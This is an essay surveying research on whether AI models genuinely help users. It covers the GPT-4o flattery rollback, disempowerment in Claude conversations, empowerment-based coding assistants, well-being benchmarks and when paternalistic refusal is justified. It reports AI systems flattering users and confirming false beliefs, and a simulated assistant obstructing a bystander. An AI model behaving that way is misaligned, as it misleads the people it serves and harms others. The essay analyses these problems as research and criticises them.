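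In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had started to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company later explained that adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training had weakened the existing checks on flattery.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looks for similar problems in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. The paper counts a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgments aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Two of these three tests use the person's own values as the standard, as the plan view does.

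A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for conversations in which the assistant confirmed dubious beliefs or the user handed over moral judgments or personal decisions. An AI model graded this potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

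Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs about reality, appeared in about 1 conversation in 1,300. But about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software. Users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and of having acted against their values in 0.018%. These figures are probably too low, since few people go back to a chatbot to report that its advice turned out badly.

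Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. The share of thumbs-up was higher than average in conversations with moderate or severe potential, and in those where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only where users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, often by expressing regret. So a man who suspects that his relatives are spying on him may well give a thumbs-up to an assistant that tells him he is right. But the people who rate conversations aren't typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more sceptical reply.

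Asking people again later should give a better measure, because they have had time to see what came of the advice. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some talked to a version that tried to build a relationship with them, and others to a cooler, more formal one. In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the difference had fallen to 4 points, and over the month they found the two kinds about equally helpful. A developer who relied on first impressions would have overestimated how much people would like the friendlier versions.

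Waiting corrects for novelty, but it doesn't help when the assistant has permanently changed someone's mind. Most of the users Sharma and colleagues found acting on false beliefs kept believing them. If a developer asked them a month later, they would probably still approve, like Bob after his conversion to conspiracy theories.

### Finished tasks and inferred preferences

A developer can check whether the assistant did the job instead of asking for opinions. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and an expert can compare a report with one written by a professional. This check suits the plan view when the task is a means to something the person wants and she doesn't mind who does it. It works badly when doing the task herself was part of the point. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, some people sent romantic partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted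 and immediately regretted it, even though Claude had completed the task each time. One cluster of these conversations included the comment "it wasn't me".

Researchers have also tried making the assistant infer what the person wants. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a framework for this in 2016, called an "assistance game". A human and a robot share a reward that only the human knows, so the robot has to infer it from what she does. Because her goals are uncertain, the robot can do better by asking her questions and letting her correct it. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes learning from people's ratings as a special case of this game, in which the human acts only to give the robot information about the reward.

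Suppose an assistant starts with even odds on whether the nurse puts midwifery or her father first. It assumes that she would accept an extra Sunday shift 80% of the time if midwifery came first, and 30% of the time if her father did. She accepts three in a row. The probability that midwifery comes first is now:

0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.3³) = 0.512 / 0.539 ≈ 95%

The assistant might then start filling her Sundays with shifts. But perhaps she accepted because her rent had gone up. If so, the program's conclusion would be wrong even though its arithmetic was right, because it had no way to account for rent.

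In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target altogether. People often construct a preference on the spot from several values, and that preference leaves out most of what the values mean to them. A single reward can't represent values that can't be measured on one scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that a rational person has to rank everything on a single scale. They propose that an assistant should instead meet standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects have agreed on.

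Their criticism supports the plan view, and London and Heidari use separate ratings for each goal for much the same reason. The proposal is harder to use as a measure of help. An accountant can be honest, discreet and competent, and still give a client advice that doesn't advance her plan. The standards for an assistant would have to include finding out what the user is trying to do, which brings back the problem of inferring the user's goals.

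### Keeping options open

Another approach is to help people without working out what they want. Researchers use the word "empowerment" for how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. They measure it in bits, as the greatest amount of information that her choice of action could carry about the resulting state of the world:

empowerment = max I(action; future state)

The maximum is over all the ways she might choose. Suppose she has four possible actions, each with a guaranteed result. If all four results differ, her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If only two are the same, it is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, and if all four are the same, it is 0.

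Ellis and colleagues used this idea to train an assistant for programmers. When the next stretch of code is predictable, writing it gives the programmer little influence over how the program turns out. So they had a language model estimate how predictable each continuation was in existing programs, and trained the assistant to supply the longest continuation whose probability was above a threshold, then stop. In the version they gave to people, the threshold works out to 1 in 16. This leaves the programmer to make the decisions that are harder to guess.

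Eighteen people tried this assistant and an ordinary one for fifteen minutes each, without knowing which was which. About 78% said they would enjoy using the new one more. It made fewer suggestions per person (about 208, compared with 333), but people accepted a larger share of them (8.1%, compared with 6.2%) and deleted less of what they accepted. These figures don't measure whether people wrote better programs. The evidence on success comes from simulations in which another AI model played the programmer. That model succeeded nearly three times as often with this assistant as with one trained in a more standard way.

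On the plan view, empowerment appeals for the same reason as judging a scholarship by the options it opens, which is that it leaves the person to choose. The weakness of both is that they count options without weighing how much they matter, so a choice among four brands of pencil gives her 2 bits of empowerment, the same as a choice among four careers. If the writer asked an assistant to block her television until she finished her novel, doing so would lower her empowerment that evening, so an assistant that maximized her empowerment over only the next few hours would refuse.

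Empowering one person can also harm somebody else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes simulations in which an assistant shares a small grid with the user it serves and a bystander. When the assistant maximised the user's empowerment, it sometimes kept the bystander from reaching her goal. In one case it moved boxes to leave only a narrow gap, then stood in it.

### Lists of goods and unstated constraints

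A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a way of scoring the answers. Some benchmarks start from a list of goods. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, which the company Gloo released in 2025, scores models on seven dimensions, including health, relationships, finances and faith. It combines the scores with a geometric mean, so a low score on one dimension pulls down the total. The total makes models easy to compare, but it depends on a view of what a balanced life contains. An assistant that never mentioned faith might perfectly suit a user with no interest in religion and still get a poor total.

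*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether assistants support people's agency, for example by encouraging them to learn. In the learning tests, a simulated student asks for guidance on a problem but doesn't want to be told the answer, and the assistant scores well if it helps her without giving the answer away. This is closer to the plan view, because the student has said that she wants to learn. An assistant trained to behave like this with everyone would get in the way of the nurse, who may only want a spreadsheet to work so that she can catch her train.

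*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) uses Sen's ideas to test whether an AI assistant has a correct view of a person's options, which a helper needs whatever the person's goals are. It contains 400 messages from fictional people whose circumstances, taken from reports by the United Nations and human rights organisations, keep them from using rights they have on paper. The messages only hint at these circumstances, because people rarely explain what they take for granted. For example, a doctoral student in the United States wants to attend her father's burial but can't because of a travel ban. An assistant that missed this might tell her to apply for an emergency visa.

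People who knew the regions correctly recognised the situation in 94.5% of a sample of 200 messages. An AI model then scored the answers of 15 models, including its own, from 1 to 5, and its scores agreed well with those of local people. Every model scored lower for giving advice the person could act on than for understanding the situation, by 24% on average. The gap was small for the best model, which scored 4.41 for understanding and 4.17 for usable advice. That model scored 4.76 for tone but only 3.08 for safety, so how caring its advice sounded was a poor guide to how safe it was.

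In one scenario, a child in Pakistan works at a brick kiln to pay off his family's inherited debt. Models advised him to communicate clearly with his father and practise mindfulness. Giving the brick carrier similar advice would treat the kiln's rules as a problem with her attitude.

These scores can also be a poor measure of help. A journalist who has decided to publish a story despite the risk of arrest may want help publishing it well, but the safest advice would be to drop it. The benchmark tests whether a model understands what people can do, so a developer would need another test of whether it understands what people care about.

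### Does using a chatbot make life better?

Benchmarks score replies, so they can't show what happens to the people who receive them. Several recent trials have followed users for weeks. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for twenty minutes, 75% later reported following its advice, but their wellbeing was no better for it. Kirk and colleagues likewise found no discernible benefit to people's psychological and social health after four weeks of conversations, but people became more attached to the friendlier versions and felt sadder when the conversations ended.

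*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested a chatbot designed to promote wellbeing in a six-week trial with 486 students. Those who used the app had more positive feelings, a stronger sense of belonging and less loneliness, but no less depression, anxiety or stress. The researchers can't rule out that some of the benefit came from taking part in something supportive rather than from the app's content. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people who talked to a companion chatbot every day for three weeks were no less lonely than people who played word games.

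Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, took AI away instead. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least fifteen minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. Software blocked more than thirty AI assistants for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. The two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move an average person past about 4% of the others. They also saw more people in person and spent no less time working. Their mood and broader wellbeing didn't change.

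Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 people answered that survey. About 8% of the people in the two-week group who described how their social lives had changed mentioned turning to others for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. If the nurse asks an assistant how to fix a dripping tap, she gets a good answer, but her father might have enjoyed explaining it to her over the phone. The assistant has helped her if we measure completed tasks, but it has also taken away a small part of her plan.

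The researchers in these trials chose the same main outcomes for everyone. In OpenAI and MIT's studies of ChatGPT, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), these were loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Most people care about these things, but a small average change in loneliness doesn't show whether the assistants helped people with what mattered most to them. Researchers could learn more by also using Goal Attainment Scaling, with a scorer who doesn't know which group each person was in.

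### What developers say they are aiming for

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, argue that work on making AI safe has focused on preventing harm. An assistant can avoid every known harm and still do little to make anyone's life better. They call for a second programme of research on systems that support flourishing while remaining safe. The authors include people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

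They compare AI safety to twentieth-century psychology, which concentrated on illness until positive psychology began to study what makes lives go well. They suggest that an assistant aiming at something good might be less likely to drift into flattery, so that developers wouldn't have to correct each fault separately. This is a conjecture, and the comparison with psychology supports it only weakly.

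Laukkonen and colleagues want flourishing to be "user-authored", meaning that people and communities decide what the system should aim at. One person might choose an assistant that simply follows instructions, and another might authorise one to hold her to her long-term goals. They warn that without this freedom, positive alignment could become paternalistic. Their position is close to the plan view, but it depends heavily on the user's choice of assistant. If she picks one that flatters her, someone still has to decide whether that choice reflects her considered values.

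In the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests, and to avoid encouraging reliance she wouldn't endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve. Anthropic also describes moralising and paternalism as disrespectful. This guidance comes closer to using considered values as the standard than any of the automatic measures do. But it is a statement of intentions, and the conversations Sharma and colleagues analysed took place the month before it was published, so they can't show how well it works.

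OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it cared less about how long people spend on ChatGPT than about whether they leave having done what they came for, and that it also tracks whether they come back. Returning is weak evidence of benefit, since the people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues grew more attached to the friendlier versions even as they found them less engaging. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec, its published rules for its models, instructing the assistant to support users' ties with other people. The results on loneliness suggest that such support matters even for assistants that people use mostly for work.

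### When an assistant may act against a request

Anyone committed to a person's long-term interests has to decide what to do when she asks for something that seems to go against them. London and Heidari answer this question using the case of the man whose friend drags him off the wrong train. They adapt the case and the first three conditions in the table from the philosopher Alan Goldman, and add the fourth condition themselves. Suppose the nurse comes home from a night shift and tells an AI assistant to email the college that she is leaving the course.

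| Condition for justified paternalism | The wrong train | The nurse's email |
|---|---|---|
| The helper knows what the person would choose if well informed and thinking clearly | The man has said he is going uptown | The assistant has months of her messages, but she may have changed her mind |
| The person doesn't know some fact that would change the choice | He hasn't noticed which train it is | She may not know that she could take a year off and return |
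| There is no way to tell the person in time | The train is about to leave | The assistant can tell her before it sends anything |
| The means are proportionate | A pull on the hand | Secretly not sending the email could cost her next term's fees |

The assistant fails the third condition, as assistants usually will, because it is already in conversation with the person making the request. It should tell her about the year off and ask whether she would like to wait until the morning. If she still wants to send the email, it should send it. The conditions are easier to meet when there are only seconds to act, as when a car brakes for a distracted driver.

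For an assistant with many users, even a low rate of error about what people want is serious. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is a mistake the person would want stopped. The assistant recognises 95% of these mistakes, but also wrongly flags 5% of the other requests. Out of a million requests, it would flag 950 real mistakes and 49,950 requests that people meant. If it blocked everything it flagged, it would be right less than 2% of the time. If it asked about each flagged request instead, it would catch the same mistakes, and the people it had wrongly flagged would lose a few seconds.

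People can also ask for interference in advance. London and Heidari mention software that stops someone from sending messages while drunk, and a system that an older adult might set up to cut off scam calls. They consider these permissible because the person chose the restriction and it is limited in time and scope. If the writer has told an assistant to block her television on weekday evenings, it can reasonably refuse to unblock it on a Tuesday evening. If she still wants the block removed the next morning, she may have revised her plan, and the assistant should remove it.

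These conditions apply only to competent adults. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about 1 conversation in 300, and they argue that in those cases immediate safety should come before empowerment. Refusing to help a user hurt someone else is a separate matter, because the refusal isn't for the user's own good.

### The monitored older adult

London and Heidari return several times to an older woman whose family puts a monitoring device in her home. The same device can be part of very different relationships. Some of the details below go beyond their example.

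| Relationship | What happens |
|---|---|
| Help | She is afraid of falling, chooses the device herself and can switch it off |
| Unjustified paternalism | Her son installs it to keep her safe, although she has told him that she cares more about privacy |
| Coercion | She accepts it because he threatens to withhold money she depends on |
| Deception | He tells her that it only detects falls, but it also records her conversations |
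| Exploitation | The manufacturer collects far more than it needs and sells it, with no regard for what she wants |
| Domination | Her son controls her money, her phone and the device, so she stops seeing a friend he dislikes |

These can overlap. London and Heidari treat paternalism and exploitation as forms of domination, since in each of them someone else's goals decide how the woman lives. A paternalist is trying to do her good, while an exploiter is after material gain. Coercion and deception are common ways of doing either. Some cases are hard to classify. If the son says he can't keep driving over every night unless she accepts the device, he may be threatening her, or he may just be telling her what he can manage.

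The device might detect every fall in all six cases, so its accuracy wouldn't show which case the woman was in. Her own rating might not either, because if her son could cut off her money, she would have a good reason to say she is happy. An evaluator would have to find out what she knows about the recordings, who receives them, and what would happen if she switched the device off.

### How much an assistant needs to know

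The son could have avoided his mistake by listening to his mother, without any recordings. Many AI assistants learn about people more intrusively, by remembering conversations or reading their files. A company can hold more information about someone's life than any friend does, and keep it for much longer.

It isn't clear that people get much in return. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss their relationships with an AI model once a day for five days. The model had a summary of a long survey about each person's life and personality for one group, summaries of their earlier conversations for another, and neither for a third. People noticed the personalisation but didn't find the personalised models any more useful or competent. The rate at which people revealed personal details grew faster in the group whose model had summaries of earlier conversations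 than in the third group, but they didn't report opening up more or feeling more regret about what they had shared.

Five days of conversation on set topics is a weak test of help with a life plan, and people can find a model useful without making progress. An assistant that had known about the nurse's father for a year might spare her many bad suggestions. Still, Akbulut and colleagues give developers a reason to show that personal data improves the help before collecting it.

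An assistant that knows too little about a person can do worse than give them a bad timetable. Many of the people described by Iranmanesh and colleagues would be in danger if they followed advice that ignored their circumstances. But some of them, such as a stateless person or someone with a condition they can't safely disclose, would also be in danger if anyone found a record of those circumstances. So explaining their circumstances to an assistant may be riskiest for the people who most need it to understand them.

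An assistant can often avoid this choice by asking only for what would change its advice. To plan the nurse's week, it needs to know that Sundays are taken, but not that her father is ill. It can also give advice that covers several situations. If someone asks how to deal with a violent employer, it can describe what to do if going to the police is safe and what to do if it isn't, so she can choose without telling it which applies.
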